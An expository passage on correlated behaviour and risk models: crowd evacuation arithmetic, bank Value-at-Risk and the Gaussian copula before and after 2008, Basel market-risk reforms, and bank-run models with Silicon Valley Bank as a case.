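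Suppose a hall holds 400 people and has two doors, each of which lets through 80 people a minute. After the alarm, everyone waits five minutes, then walks 30 meters to a door at 1.2 meters per second, which takes 25 seconds. The queue takes another two and a half minutes to clear, so the last person leaves 7 minutes and 55 seconds after the alarm. If smoke makes the hall deadly at 7 minutes, 147 people are still inside. The table shows what happens if one of these conditions changes.

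| Change | Last person out | Still inside at 7:00 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7:55 | 147 |
| Everyone walks twice as fast | 7:43 | 113 |
| A third door | 7:05 | 20 |
| The delay is half as long | 5:25 | 0 |
| Everyone uses the same door | 10:25 | 273 |

Doubling the walking speed saves about 12 seconds, while halving the delay saves two and a half minutes, so a designer who worries mainly about people rushing for the doors would spend money on the wrong part of the problem.

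Crowding at one exit can be a greater danger than delay. When fire broke out at the Station nightclub in Rhode Island in February 2003, conditions became deadly in about 90 seconds. NIST found that roughly two thirds of the people inside tried to leave by the main entrance, where a crush blocked the way. One hundred people died. A faster reaction would have helped some of them, but spreading out among the exits would have helped far more.

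### Orderly behavior that is not independent

The behavior of polite, helpful people can still be highly correlated, because families and friends tend to wait for each other, leave by the door they came in through and respond to the same announcement. Suppose each of the 400 people in the hall has a 10 percent chance of ignoring the alarm. If they decide independently, about 40 stay on average, and the chance that 100 or more stay is less than 1 in 10^16. If they sit at 40 tables of ten and each table decides together, the average is still 40, but the chance that 100 or more stay is about 1 in 200. If everyone follows one manager, who has a 10 percent chance of dismissing the alarm, there is a 10 percent chance that all 400 stay.

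Early theorists described crowds either as a single mind or as a collection of unconnected individuals, according to *From Mindless Masses to Small Groups* (Templeton, Drury and Philippides, 2015). In statistical terms, these views imply correlations of 1 and 0 between people's behavior, and the evidence from evacuations fits neither. Some simulations now include social ties, such as the model of more than 400 people at the Station nightclub in *A Computational Study of the Station Nightclub Fire Accounting for Social Relationships* (El-Tawil, Fang and colleagues, 2017). In *Where the Smoke Was Coming From*, Young (2024) used police statements and evacuation maps from the Beverly Hills fire to test whether rules from an earlier model of the Station fire also worked there. Her study includes the club's employees, who had to weigh their own escape against their responsibility for guests. Staff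 influence many people at once, so their training can change the whole crowd's behavior for better or worse.

### Officials who expect panic

The belief that the public will panic can create danger, because it gives officials a reason to withhold warnings. Clarke reports that during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, representatives of the utility did not tell the public, or even government officials, how serious the situation was, because they wanted to limit panic. He also argues that when reassurances prove false, people learn to distrust the next announcement.

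In the hall with 400 people, suppose the manager holds back the alarm for two minutes because he fears a rush. Nobody then reaches a door before 7:25, so all 400 are still inside when the hall becomes deadly. Suppose instead that he gives a clear, early warning that halves the delay but also makes people push. If the pushing lengthens the queue by 20 percent, at the upper end of the range from competitive door trials, the last person leaves at 5:55. This calculation leaves out the risk of a crush, but in this example holding back the alarm would be safer only if the warning caused a very serious blockage.

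British planning documents have long referred to panic. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* (Drury, Carter and colleagues, 2019) describes a search of 47 guidance documents published up to 2011, nine of which used the word. More recent advice for British practitioners, summarized in Working With Crowds' *Public behaviour in response to perceived hostile threats*, instead calls spontaneous public cooperation a crucial part of emergency planning.

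Early warnings also have drawbacks. Barr and colleagues note that false alarms raise questions about government campaigns that urge people to watch for terrorists, since greater vigilance may make people flee more often when there is no danger. A warning that identifies the danger and the exit to use gives people better information than the sight of others running. But it also sends many people to the same exit at once, so that exit must have room for them.

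## Value-at-Risk and the Gaussian copula before and after 2008

Investors can sell only if somebody else will buy. In August 2007 many of them tried to sell the same assets at once, and over the next year and a half banks lost far more than their risk models had allowed for. Those models were close to being probability bounds in the formal sense. They gave the loss that a bank would exceed on only one day in a hundred, or the chance that a security built from mortgages would default. Each figure depended on an assumption about how closely prices or defaults would move together, which banks and rating agencies had based mostly on data from calm years.

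### Value-at-Risk and bank capital

A portfolio's Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the level that its loss should exceed with only a small, stated probability over a stated period. If L is tomorrow's loss, the one-day VaR at 99 percent confidence is the number v for which P(L > v) = 0.01. VaR puts no limit on how far the loss may exceed v.

Many banks calculate VaR by historical simulation. According to its annual filing for 2007, the Swiss bank UBS applied the market movements of the previous five years to its current positions and took as its VaR the loss that only 1 percent of the results exceeded. With about 1,250 trading days, that is roughly the thirteenth-worst result. The method needs no formula for correlation, because it reproduces whatever joint movements occurred in those five years. If two markets seldom fell together in those years, the calculation treats holding both as diversification.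 In 2006, the UBS investment bank's separate ten-day VaRs for equities, interest rates, currencies and commodities averaged 700 million Swiss francs in total. The VaR of the combined portfolio averaged 420 million, or 40 percent less.

In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, began to let banks use their own VaR models to calculate the capital they must hold against trading losses. The requirement was generally at least three times the recent average of the ten-day VaR. Under the Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), supervisors check the models by counting exceptions, the days on which the trading loss exceeded the one-day VaR. An accurate model should have about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days. The capital multiplier stays at three for up to four exceptions, rises for five to nine, and becomes four for ten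 or more, at which point supervisors also presume that the model is faulty.

If exceptions are independent, an accurate model has an 11 percent chance of five or more in a year, but only a 0.03 percent chance of ten or more. The Saudi central bank's version of the rules, *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, explains that either an accurate or an inaccurate model could produce results in the middle zone.

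### Exceptions at UBS

UBS had 29 exceptions in 2007, which it attributed to the market turmoil that began at the end of July. That is more than one for every four trading days after that in the year. UBS reported 50 exceptions for 2008 in its filing for that year. If an accurate model produced exceptions independently, the chance of 50 or more in a year would be below 1 in 10^47.

The exceptions of 2007 were the bank's first since 1998. An accurate model should have produced about 20 from 1999 to 2006, and the chance of it producing none was about 1 in 500 million. So the model probably overstated risk for most of a decade and then greatly understated it. Over the ten years to 2008 it had 79 exceptions, about three times the expected 25, but all 79 came in the last 17 months. A supervisor who saw eight years without exceptions had good reason to think the bank was prudent, but no information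 about what would happen if its hedges failed.

UBS attributed the exceptions of 2008 mainly to extreme price moves and to positions that stopped moving in line with the hedges meant to offset them. It added that VaR based on a five-year history responds slowly when markets become volatile. The exceptions came from only part of the bank's business. At the start of 2008 it had removed its subprime mortgage positions (loans to borrowers with weak credit) and several related holdings from VaR because nobody was trading them.

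That removal helps explain why VaR offered so little protection. The bank's ten-day regulatory VaR averaged 373 million francs in 2008, so even a multiplier of four would have required only about 1.5 billion in capital. In its annual report of March 2009, UBS put its 2008 loss at 20.9 billion. *UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008* attributes the loss to American real estate. Comparing the two figures gives an idea of how much risk lay outside the measure, though it does not test VaR, which covers ten days of trading and not a year of write-downs.

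### David Li's copula

Historical simulation needs a long record of prices. A pool of loans has no comparable record of defaults, because a borrower who defaults has usually left the data. In *On Default Correlation* (2000), David Li of the RiskMetrics Group, a risk-modeling firm, addressed this by borrowing the idea of survival time from actuaries. Each borrower has a random time until default, and the model simulates those times so that they are correlated.

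1. For each borrower i, find the probability Fᵢ(t) of default by time t. Li took this from the extra yield that investors demand on the borrower's bonds. If the risk is constant at h per year, F(t) = 1 − exp(−ht).
2. Draw one number Yᵢ per borrower from a joint normal distribution, with mean 0, variance 1 and a chosen correlation between each pair.
3. Convert each Yᵢ into a number between 0 and 1 with the standard normal distribution function Φ, so that uᵢ = Φ(Yᵢ).
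4. Find the default time at which Fᵢ reaches uᵢ. With h = 0.1, a draw of −1 gives u = 0.159 and a default after 1.7 years. A draw of 0 gives 6.9 years.
5. Work out what the contract would pay, repeat many times and average.

A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. These steps use the Gaussian copula, which takes its dependence structure from a joint normal distribution. Changing the correlation affects how likely borrowers are to default together, but not each borrower's own default risk.

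The correlation between defaults can greatly affect the price. In one of Li's examples, a contract pays a dollar if any of five companies defaults within two years. If each company's hazard rate h and the interest rate are both 10 percent, the contract is worth 58 cents when the companies are independent and 16 cents when they are perfectly correlated, because five companies that always default together are no more likely to produce a default than one.

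Li presented the Gaussian copula as one possible choice, not as a discovery about how companies fail. He wrote that the separate default curves are compatible with many joint distributions, so the problem has no unique solution, and he listed other copulas. The earlier depositor examples likewise had identical individual risks but very different chances of a run. For the correlations, Li suggested using those in CreditMetrics, an existing credit model, which are correlations between companies' asset values rather than between their defaults.

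### The one-factor version

A pool of 1,000 loans has almost half a million pairs, too many to estimate separately. Banks and rating agencies therefore often simplified the model. The one-factor version, which the mathematician Oldřich Vasicek had developed for loan portfolios, gives each borrower a hidden variable

Xᵢ = √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · Zᵢ.

M is a standard normal factor that all borrowers share, such as the state of the economy, and Zᵢ is the borrower's own luck. The borrower defaults if Xᵢ falls below Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the default probability. ρ is the correlation between the hidden variables. The correlation between defaults is much smaller, about 0.03 when ρ = 0.1 and p = 5 percent.

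Once M is known, defaults are independent, and each has probability

p(M) = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ · M)/√(1 − ρ)].

In a large pool, the share of loans that default is then very close to p(M). This is the random level from de Finetti's theorem, with a particular formula for how the level varies. The share exceeds x with probability

Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) · Φ⁻¹(x))/√ρ].

For p = 5 percent, it gives these results.

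| Share of loans that default | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | 8.7% | 13.2% | 15.1% |
| Over 20% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 5.8% |
| Over 30% | 0.01% | 0.4% | 2.5% |

An investor who loses money only if more than 20 percent of the loans default faces 16 times as much risk at ρ = 0.4 as at ρ = 0.1. The average number of defaults is the same at both values of ρ, so a few quiet years would give little indication of which is right.

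### Why the Gaussian copula has no tail dependence

Suppose one borrower has an outcome so bad that it had only a probability q of occurring. Tail dependence, written λ, is the chance that another borrower has an equally bad outcome, in the limit as q goes to zero:

λ = lim P(U₂ ≤ q | U₁ ≤ q).

For the Gaussian copula, λ is zero whenever ρ is below 1. If one borrower's hidden variable is at −k, the other's is centered on −ρk, with a spread that does not depend on k. To reach −k as well, the second variable has to fall a further (1 − ρ)k because of factors specific to that borrower. That distance grows with k, so the more extreme one borrower's outcome is, the more likely it is to be confined to that borrower.

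One of the alternatives in Li's paper mixes independence and perfect correlation. With probability w the two borrowers share a single draw, and otherwise their draws are independent. Its tail dependence is w. If w is 0.146, it matches a Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.4 for events with a probability of 5 percent, but not for rarer ones.

| Probability of the event for each borrower | Chance the other has it too, Gaussian | Chance the other has it too, mixture |
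|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 19% | 19% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 15% |

Data on ordinary defaults could hardly distinguish the two copulas, since for pairs of loans with a 5 percent default risk they agree exactly.

The choice of copula can raise the estimated risk for some investors in a large pool and lower it for others. If all borrowers share one draw with probability 0.146 and otherwise default independently, the chance that over 20 percent default is 0.7 percent, compared with 5.8 percent under the Gaussian copula. The chance that over 90 percent default is also 0.7 percent, compared with about 1 in 66,000 under the Gaussian copula. Ignoring tail dependence therefore mainly understates the risk of securities that lose money only when nearly all borrowers default, and it can overstate other risks.

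### Pooling and re-pooling

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a fund that holds loans or bonds and sells ranked claims on them, called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses and the senior tranche the last. In *The Economics of Structured Finance*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) give an example with two bonds, each of which has a 10 percent chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays a dollar. The junior tranche fails if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche fails only if both do. If defaults are independent, the senior tranche has a 1 percent chance of failing and the junior tranche a 19 percent chance. If defaults are perfectly correlated, the senior tranche has a 10 percent chance of failing, so pooling has made it no safer than a single bond.

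A bank can then pool the junior tranche with one from another such fund and divide the pool into senior and junior tranches again. The new senior tranche fails only if both of the original junior tranches do, which has a probability of 3.6 percent if the bonds default independently. So the bank can use the parts that other investors didn't want to make a security safer than any of the original bonds. A CDO built from the tranches of other CDOs is called a CDO-squared.

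Coval and colleagues tested how sensitive such securities are to errors. They simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, with a 5 percent probability of default over five years, a recovery of half the face value and a default correlation of 0.2 within each pool. A junior tranche took losses up to 6 percent of a pool, a mezzanine tranche took losses from 6 to 12 percent, and a senior tranche took the rest. The senior tranche, 88 percent of each pool by value, earned a rating of AAA, the highest grade. They then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches, which had the lowest investment-grade rating, and divided the new pool the same way. Both the mezzanine and senior tranches of the new pool earned AAA.

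If the true default probability was 10 percent, the original senior tranche lost only 0.01 percent of its expected payment, although its rating fell. The mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared lost half of its expected payment, and its rating fell from AAA to below the bottom of the scale. Even at 7.5 percent, its rating fell to the edge of investment grade. Raising the correlation within each pool from 0.2 to 0.6 cut this tranche's expected payment by a quarter.

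The simulation keeps the correlation between pools at zero throughout, which is a generous assumption. Each mezzanine tranche had about a 2 percent chance of default, so on average fewer than one of the 40 would default, and a 6 percent cushion was ample. But a fall in house prices could hit all 40 pools at once, and the cushion would then be useless.

Mortgage CDOs were mostly of this re-pooled kind, because the mortgage bonds they bought were already tranches of earlier pools. They also held many of the same bonds. *Collateral Damage*, a 2011 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, traced about 5,500 BBB-rated subprime bonds and found that CDOs had bought them, or contracts that copied their performance, some 37,000 times. An investor who spread money over several CDOs could therefore be exposed to the same mortgages several times over.

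### How the AAA ratings performed

By mid-2007, 37,000 structured securities in the United States alone were rated AAA, the top rating. According to Coval and colleagues, about 60 percent of structured products worldwide had a AAA rating, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate bonds. During 2007 the rating agency Moody's downgraded 14 percent of the tranches it had originally rated AAA in CDOs of asset-backed securities, the group that includes mortgage CDOs. Of 30 such AAA tranches that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 fell to "junk", the grades below investment quality.

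Those figures stop before the worst of the crisis. The Philadelphia economists later estimated that CDOs of this kind, originally valued at $641 billion, would lose $420 billion, or 65 percent. That total includes the junior tranches, but they were a small part of most deals, so losses this large had to reach deep into the AAA tranches.

AAA mortgage securities that nobody had re-pooled did far better. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found in 2018 that American mortgage securities issued without a government guarantee and initially rated AAA had lost only 2.3 percent on average by 2013. The contrast matches the simulation by Coval and colleagues, in which the senior tranche of a single pool withstood large errors and the re-pooled tranches did not. Tranching can therefore support a fairly robust guarantee, provided the margin is wide and nobody builds another guarantee on the tranches meant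 to absorb the errors.

### The formula, its inputs or the institutions

Many journalists blamed the Gaussian copula itself for the crisis, most famously in a 2009 Wired article that called it the formula that killed Wall Street. The mathematicians Catherine Donnelly and Paul Embrechts discussed its defects, including the missing tail dependence, in *The Devil Is in the Tails* (2010), but they did not accept that mathematics had caused the crisis. Since 1999, Embrechts and two colleagues had been circulating a paper on the dangers of relying on correlation, so a warning was available years before the crisis.

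The one-factor model allows a rough comparison between the effects of a bad formula and bad inputs. With a default probability p of 5 percent and a correlation ρ of 0.1, the chance that over 20 percent of loans default is 0.4 percent. Raising ρ to 0.4 increases that chance to 5.8 percent. If ρ stays at 0.1, the chance is 6.3 percent when p is 10 percent and 23 percent when p is 15 percent. A modeler with the right default probability and a poor copula would have been much closer to the truth than one with a good copula and the wrong default probability.

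The default probabilities were badly wrong. Subprime lending grew from about $97 billion in 1996 to $600 billion in 2006, so most of the loans were too new to have a useful record. Over the same years, lenders asked for less and less proof of borrowers' incomes. The existing record came from a period when house prices had fallen in some regions but not nationally. Between 2006 and 2012, they fell by more than a quarter nationwide.

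Dividing the blame between default probability and correlation is somewhat artificial, because a national fall in house prices changes both. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that prices fall, and that 32 percent of loans default if they do and 2 percent if they don't. The average default rate is 5 percent, as in the table, but there is a 10 percent chance that more than 20 percent of loans default. This calculation doesn't require a copula, but it does require accepting that house prices might fall nationwide.

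The third diagnosis is that people inside the institutions knew the models were weak and had reasons to use them anyway. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears interviewed specialists who built and used these models, and found that many had disliked the Gaussian copula well before the crisis. Banks kept it partly because it gave traders, accountants and auditors a common way to value a deal, which let traders book the profit at once. Rating agencies had a financial interest too. Coval and colleagues report that structured finance brought in 44 percent of Moody's revenue in 2006, more than its traditional business of rating corporate bonds.

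UBS is a useful case because it published so much about its own mistakes. It conceded that its controls had not identified its mortgage positions as a concentration, since most had high ratings and it grouped them only by broad type. It also admitted to putting too much emphasis on growth, particularly in how it paid people. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, then the country's bank supervisor, investigated whether UBS had recognized the extent of its subprime exposure only in August 2007, and if so why (*UBS Subprime Report*, 2008).

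The inputs probably explain most of the size of the losses, and the institutions explain why so few people corrected the inputs. The formula seems least important. Historical simulation uses neither a Gaussian copula nor a normal distribution, yet the UBS VaR model, which relied on it, broke down in the same months. Both methods estimated dependence from years in which house prices had not fallen nationally. The formula did make the error easier to overlook, though, because a single number ρ looks measurable.

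### Endogenous risk and August 2007

A bank that sells because of its risk model pushes prices down for everyone, but all three diagnoses treat the market as unaffected by the bank's actions. Economists call risk endogenous when market participants create it by reacting to each other or to their own measures of risk.

Suppose ten banks each hold $10 billion of the same bonds. The one-day VaR is 2 percent, or $200 million per bank, which is also each bank's limit. After a bad week the estimated VaR rises to 2.5 percent. Each bank now has to cut its holding to $8 billion to stay within the limit, so together they try to sell $20 billion. If that lowers the price sharply, the next VaR estimate is higher still and they have to sell again, even though the rule each bank follows would be sensible for a bank alone in the market.

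In a 2002 paper, Jón Daníelsson argued that statistics from stable periods are a poor guide to a crisis, because people who normally act differently from each other act alike under stress. He and Hyun Song Shin compared this to London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway on its opening day in June 2000. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which pushed the bridge the same way at the same time and made it sway more. Daníelsson's 2002 paper also added a corollary to Goodhart's law, that a risk model breaks down when regulators use it to control risk. If so, VaR failed partly because people responded strategically to its use in regulation.

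The clearest episode came in the second week of August 2007, among hedge funds that used computer models to buy some stocks and sell others short (a bet that their price will fall). Such funds aim to earn the same whether the market rises or falls. Several large ones lost heavily within days, although the American stock market rose on August 7 and 8. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo could not see the funds' holdings, so they simulated a simple, similar strategy that buys the previous day's worst-performing stocks and sells short the best. It lost 1.2 percent on August 7, 2.8 percent on August 8 and 2.9 percent on August 9, then gained 5.9 percent on August 10.

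These funds invested borrowed money. With positions worth eight times its capital, which Khandani and Lo thought plausible for the time, a fund following the strategy would have lost about 25 percent in three days and gained 24 percent on the fourth. A fund that kept its positions would have ended the week down about 7 percent, while one that sold everything on Thursday evening to satisfy its lenders would have missed the gain and been left with the 25 percent loss.

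Khandani and Lo concluded that at least one large fund had sold in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash for losses on mortgages. Its sales moved prices against every fund with similar positions, and some of those funds then sold too. The quick rebound supports this explanation, since price falls caused by bad news about the companies would not have reversed within a day. UBS likewise described market participants in that quarter leaving "crowded trades" as they cut their borrowing. Still, the evidence is indirect, and it concerns hedge funds with nervous lenders more than banks with VaR limits. It shows that similar strategies can create a correlation absent from earlier price records, but it does not establish how much VaR regulation contributed to the wider crisis.

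UBS's figures illustrate how the feedback could start. As data from the collapse entered the five-year history the bank used to calculate VaR, the measured VaR of positions it already held kept rising. Its ten-day VaR ranged from 288 million to 833 million francs during 2007. UBS wanted to reduce its mortgage positions, but there were hardly any buyers.

### Expected shortfall and stressed calibration

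As a quick fix in 2009, the Basel Committee required banks to calculate a second VaR from a year of severe stress. The Committee's larger reform, published in 2016 and revised in 2019, replaces VaR in the capital calculation with expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 2.5 percent of outcomes.

If losses follow a normal distribution, the change makes almost no difference, because expected shortfall at this level is 2.34 standard deviations and the 99 percent VaR is 2.33. The change matters for positions that rarely lose but lose heavily when they do. A position with a 0.9 percent chance of losing $100 million has a 99 percent VaR of zero, because the loss is rarer than 1 percent. Its expected shortfall is (0.9/2.5) × $100 million, or $36 million. Two such positions that are independent have a 1.8 percent chance of at least one loss, so their combined VaR rises to $100 million,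 as if diversification had created the risk. Their combined expected shortfall is $72 million, exactly twice that of one.

The reform also requires banks to scale expected shortfall to the 12-month period that would have been worst for their current portfolio, searching back at least to 2007, so a crisis stays in the data even after a calm decade. Because the measure already includes this stress, it should jump less when markets turn, which weakens the spiral of selling. Banks must also measure the risk of hard-to-sell positions over periods of up to 120 days instead of ten.

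Another rule limits the credit a bank gets for diversification. The bank calculates its expected shortfall once using its own estimates of how different kinds of risk move together, and once by adding up the separate figures. The requirement is the average of the two results. Applied to the UBS averages for 2006, this would raise the figure from 420 million francs to 560 million, halfway to the total without any diversification. The rule keeps a bank from relying fully on its own correlation estimates, without requiring regulators to know the right ones.

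Backtesting still uses VaR, counting the days on which losses exceed it, because counting these exceptions takes much less data than checking an average of rare losses. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that the test now also applies to each trading desk. A desk that fails loses permission to use its own model.

### The Basel rules in late 2026

The Committee set the reform's starting date as January 2022, then postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. Canada and Japan had applied it by 2024, and Switzerland did so in January 2025. The European Union postponed it to January 2027. Britain chose the same date, and its regulator later proposed waiting until January 2028 for the part that lets banks use their own models. American regulators published a version in July 2023, but after strong objections from banks they announced in September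 2024 that they would rewrite it. In late 2026, banks in London, Paris and Frankfurt still calculate their requirements with VaR and the stressed VaR introduced in 2009.

The reform deals more directly with bad inputs than with the other two faults, through the stressed period and the limit on diversification. But it relies on stresses that have already happened. A bank that searched its records in 2006 for the worst year would not have found a national fall in house prices. The rule also leads many banks to prepare for a repeat of the same year, 2008. They may therefore hold similar positions, which is the condition for endogenous risk.

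The formula is still largely in use. Expected shortfall measures how large the losses in the tail are, but the tail comes from whatever model the bank supplies. Separate Basel rules for loans that banks keep on their books still use the one-factor Gaussian formula, with ρ fixed at 0.15 for home mortgages and a confidence level of 99.9 percent. For a pool with p = 5 percent, banks must therefore prepare for about 31 percent of the loans to default. A high confidence level can make up for a good deal of missing tail dependence, but nobody can check a one-in-a-thousand-years figure against experience.

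Desk-level tests make it harder to hide one bad model inside a bank-wide average. Under the reform, banks can no longer use their own models to set market-risk capital for securitizations such as mortgage CDOs and must apply standard charges instead. The market-risk rules do not cover how banks pay traders or who pays the rating agencies, which were among the reasons people kept using models they did not believe.

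## Bank runs and self-fulfilling expectations

The hedge funds that sold in August 2007 might have kept their positions if they had expected the other funds to keep theirs. A correlated shift is self-fulfilling when each person's best action depends on what she expects others to do, so that the same facts can lead either to a run or to no run. A depositor in a sound bank has no reason to withdraw if she expects everyone else to leave their money there. If she expects a run, she should withdraw quickly, because the last people to arrive may get nothing. Each of the 10,000 depositors in the earlier example had a fixed chance of withdrawing, but here that chance depends on what she expects the others to do, so a widespread expectation of a run is enough to cause one.

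### The Diamond-Dybvig model

The standard model of such runs comes from a 1983 article by Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig, who shared a Nobel prize for this work in 2022. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) explains the model with an example. A hundred people have a dollar each. They can invest it in a project that pays two dollars after two years, but only the original dollar if stopped after one. Twenty-five of them will need their money after one year, and nobody knows in advance who they will be.

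Someone who invests alone gets $1 if she needs the money early and $2 otherwise. In the example, people dislike this risk enough to prefer a bank account that pays $1.28 after one year or $1.81 after two, even though the account pays slightly less on average. The bank can keep this promise if only the 25 people who need money early withdraw after one year. It stops $32 worth of projects to pay them, and the remaining $68 grows to $136, or $1.81 for each of the 75 who waited.

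If a share f of the depositors withdraw after one year, each person who waits receives

2(1 − 1.28f)/(1 − f).

| People who withdraw early | Payment to each person who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.63 |
| 50 | $1.44 |
| 57 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | nothing |

Waiting pays less than $1.28 once f exceeds 56.25 percent. If the 75 patient depositors all expect more withdrawals than that, they withdraw too, and the bank runs out of money after paying 78 people. Both the calm outcome and the run are equilibria, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only her own action. The projects, the promises and the depositors' needs are the same in both cases.

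Small surprises do not start a run in this model. A patient depositor who expects 27 withdrawals instead of 25 still prefers to wait. A run starts only if depositors expect more than 56 withdrawals, and Diamond argues that this takes an event that nearly everyone sees and believes others see. A newspaper story can be enough even if many readers know it is wrong, because they may expect other people to act on it. He adds that a bank has good reason to build a large lobby, since passersby who see a line in the street may conclude that a run has started.

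The bank could rule out runs by paying only $1 to those who withdrew after one year. Those who waited would then get $2 no matter how many others withdrew, but the account would be no better than investing alone.

Some critics doubt that historical runs worked this way. A Cato Institute essay argues that the theory is based more on myths about American banking than on its history. It cites Barrie Wigmore's view that people in 1933 withdrew money from banks they considered sound because they expected Franklin Roosevelt to devalue the dollar and wanted gold. On that view, the 1933 run was a response to a common shock. The model shows that expectations alone can cause a run, but not that they usually do. It also gives no probability for either equilibrium, so a verifier could conclude only that the bank survives if people expect it to.

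### One threshold instead of two equilibria

*Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (Goldstein and Pauzner, 2005) uses a method called global games to derive the probability of a bank run. In this version of the model, the project can fail, and its chance of success depends on the state of the economy. Each depositor has her own estimate of that state, which is slightly too high or too low.

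A patient depositor withdraws if prospects are bad enough and waits if they are good enough, whatever the others do. If her estimate of them is just above the bad range, she knows that many others have lower estimates and will withdraw, so she withdraws too. The same reasoning then applies to someone with a slightly better estimate, and so on upward. Similar reasoning works downward from the good range. Goldstein and Pauzner prove that only one pattern is consistent with both lines of reasoning, in which patient depositors withdraw if their estimate is below a threshold and wait if it is above.

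We can calculate the threshold if we assume that depositors care only about the average amount they receive and that their estimates are very precise. A depositor whose estimate is exactly at the threshold cannot tell how it ranks among the others, so she considers every share of withdrawals between 25 and 100 percent equally likely. The threshold is the chance of success at which this belief leaves her indifferent between withdrawing and waiting.

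| Promised payment after one year | A run occurs if the chance of success is below |
|---|---|
| $1.00 | 50% |
| $1.05 | 66% |
| $1.10 | 80% |

If the bank promises early withdrawers $1.00, depositors run only when stopping the project is better anyway. If it promises $1.10, a patient depositor withdraws regardless of what the others do when the chance of success is below 57 percent. Between 57 and 80 percent, she withdraws only because she expects the other patient depositors to withdraw. Goldstein and Pauzner call such runs panic-based, although the depositors in the model don't lose self-control.

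Given the threshold, someone who knows how often the economy falls into each state can calculate how often runs will occur and see how a more generous promise makes them more frequent. The model also explains why runs tend to follow bad news that would not have ruined the bank by itself.

But daily withdrawals give almost no warning of a run, as in Granovetter's riot. When the bank promises $1.10, 25 percent of depositors withdraw whether the chance of success is 99 percent or 81 percent, but all of them withdraw at 79 percent. Supervisors also cannot observe depositors' estimates, so they would struggle to find the threshold for a real bank. The result also requires depositors to rely mainly on private information. If everyone sees the same precise public news, both calm and a run can become possible again.

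### The Liquidity Coverage Ratio

Supervisors do not try to predict which outcome will occur. They assume that, under stress, a fixed share of each kind of deposit will leave, and they make large banks hold enough liquid assets to pay it. The Basel Committee's Liquidity Coverage Ratio (LCR), which took its current form in 2013, is

LCR = high-quality liquid assets / net cash outflows over 30 days of stress.

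It must normally be at least 100 percent. Liquid assets are mainly central-bank reserves and government bonds. The international standard assumes these outflows for the main kinds of deposit.

| Kind of deposit | Share assumed to leave within 30 days |
|---|---|
| Stable, insured household deposits | 3–5% |
| Other household deposits | 10% or more |
| Uninsured business deposits needed for payroll and payments | 25% |
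| Other business deposits, fully insured | 20% |
| Other business deposits, not fully insured | 40% |
| Most other deposits from financial firms | 100% |

Suppose a bank has $60 billion in the first category at 5 percent, $20 billion in the second at 10 percent and $20 billion in the fifth at 40 percent. Its assumed outflow is 3 + 2 + 8 = $13 billion, which it can calculate without knowing which customers will leave. Each rate is a ceiling on the random level of withdrawals described earlier for exchangeable depositors, and the guarantee applies only if withdrawals stay below that ceiling.

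The Committee based its scenario on the shocks that banks suffered in the crisis that began in 2007, when runs took longer. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, lost $16.7 billion, or 9 percent of its deposits, over about ten days in September 2008. The rates also reflect judgment and negotiation. The 2010 version assumed that 75 percent of the deposits in the fifth category would leave, and the 2013 revision cut this to 40 percent.

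### Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of its 2023 review of the failure, reports that SVB's parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. SVB put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Companies backed by venture capital held more than half of its deposits. About 94 percent of deposits were uninsured, compared with 41 percent at other large banks.

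On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day. That evening and the following morning, the bank told supervisors that it expected depositors to withdraw over $100 billion more on March 10. California's regulator closed the bank that morning. SVB had about $173 billion in deposits at the end of 2022, so customers withdrew about 23 percent of that amount in one day, and the bank expected the total to reach roughly 80 percent in two.

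The LCR did not yet apply to SVB. The Federal Reserve calculated that in February 2023 the bank would have met the reduced version planned for it, with a ratio of 102.5 percent. Under the full version its ratio would have been 82.6 percent, a shortfall of about $14 billion. These figures imply that the full rule assumed net outflows of about $80 billion over 30 days, or $2.7 billion a day. Withdrawals on March 9 alone were 15 times that daily average.

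A bank with the full $80 billion could have met all of Thursday's withdrawals but less than half of those expected on Friday. It would also have had to turn its securities into cash overnight. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, SVB had pledged little collateral to the discount window, the Federal Reserve's standing facility for lending to banks, and had never made a test transaction there. Stricter rules might have led SVB to run its business differently, but the Federal Reserve acknowledges in its *Key Takeaways* that they may not have prevented the failure.

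A 40 percent outflow is a cautious assumption for a bank with thousands of unrelated business customers, who hear different news and need cash at different times. SVB's customers shared investors, worked in the same industry and faced the same slump in funding. Martin Gruenberg, who then chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), told Congress that the ten largest accounts together held $13.3 billion. The Federal Reserve's review describes a concentrated network of investors and technology firms that withdrew "in a coordinated manner". The run therefore combined a common shock, from rising interest rates and falling investment, with contagion and probably some deliberate coordination.

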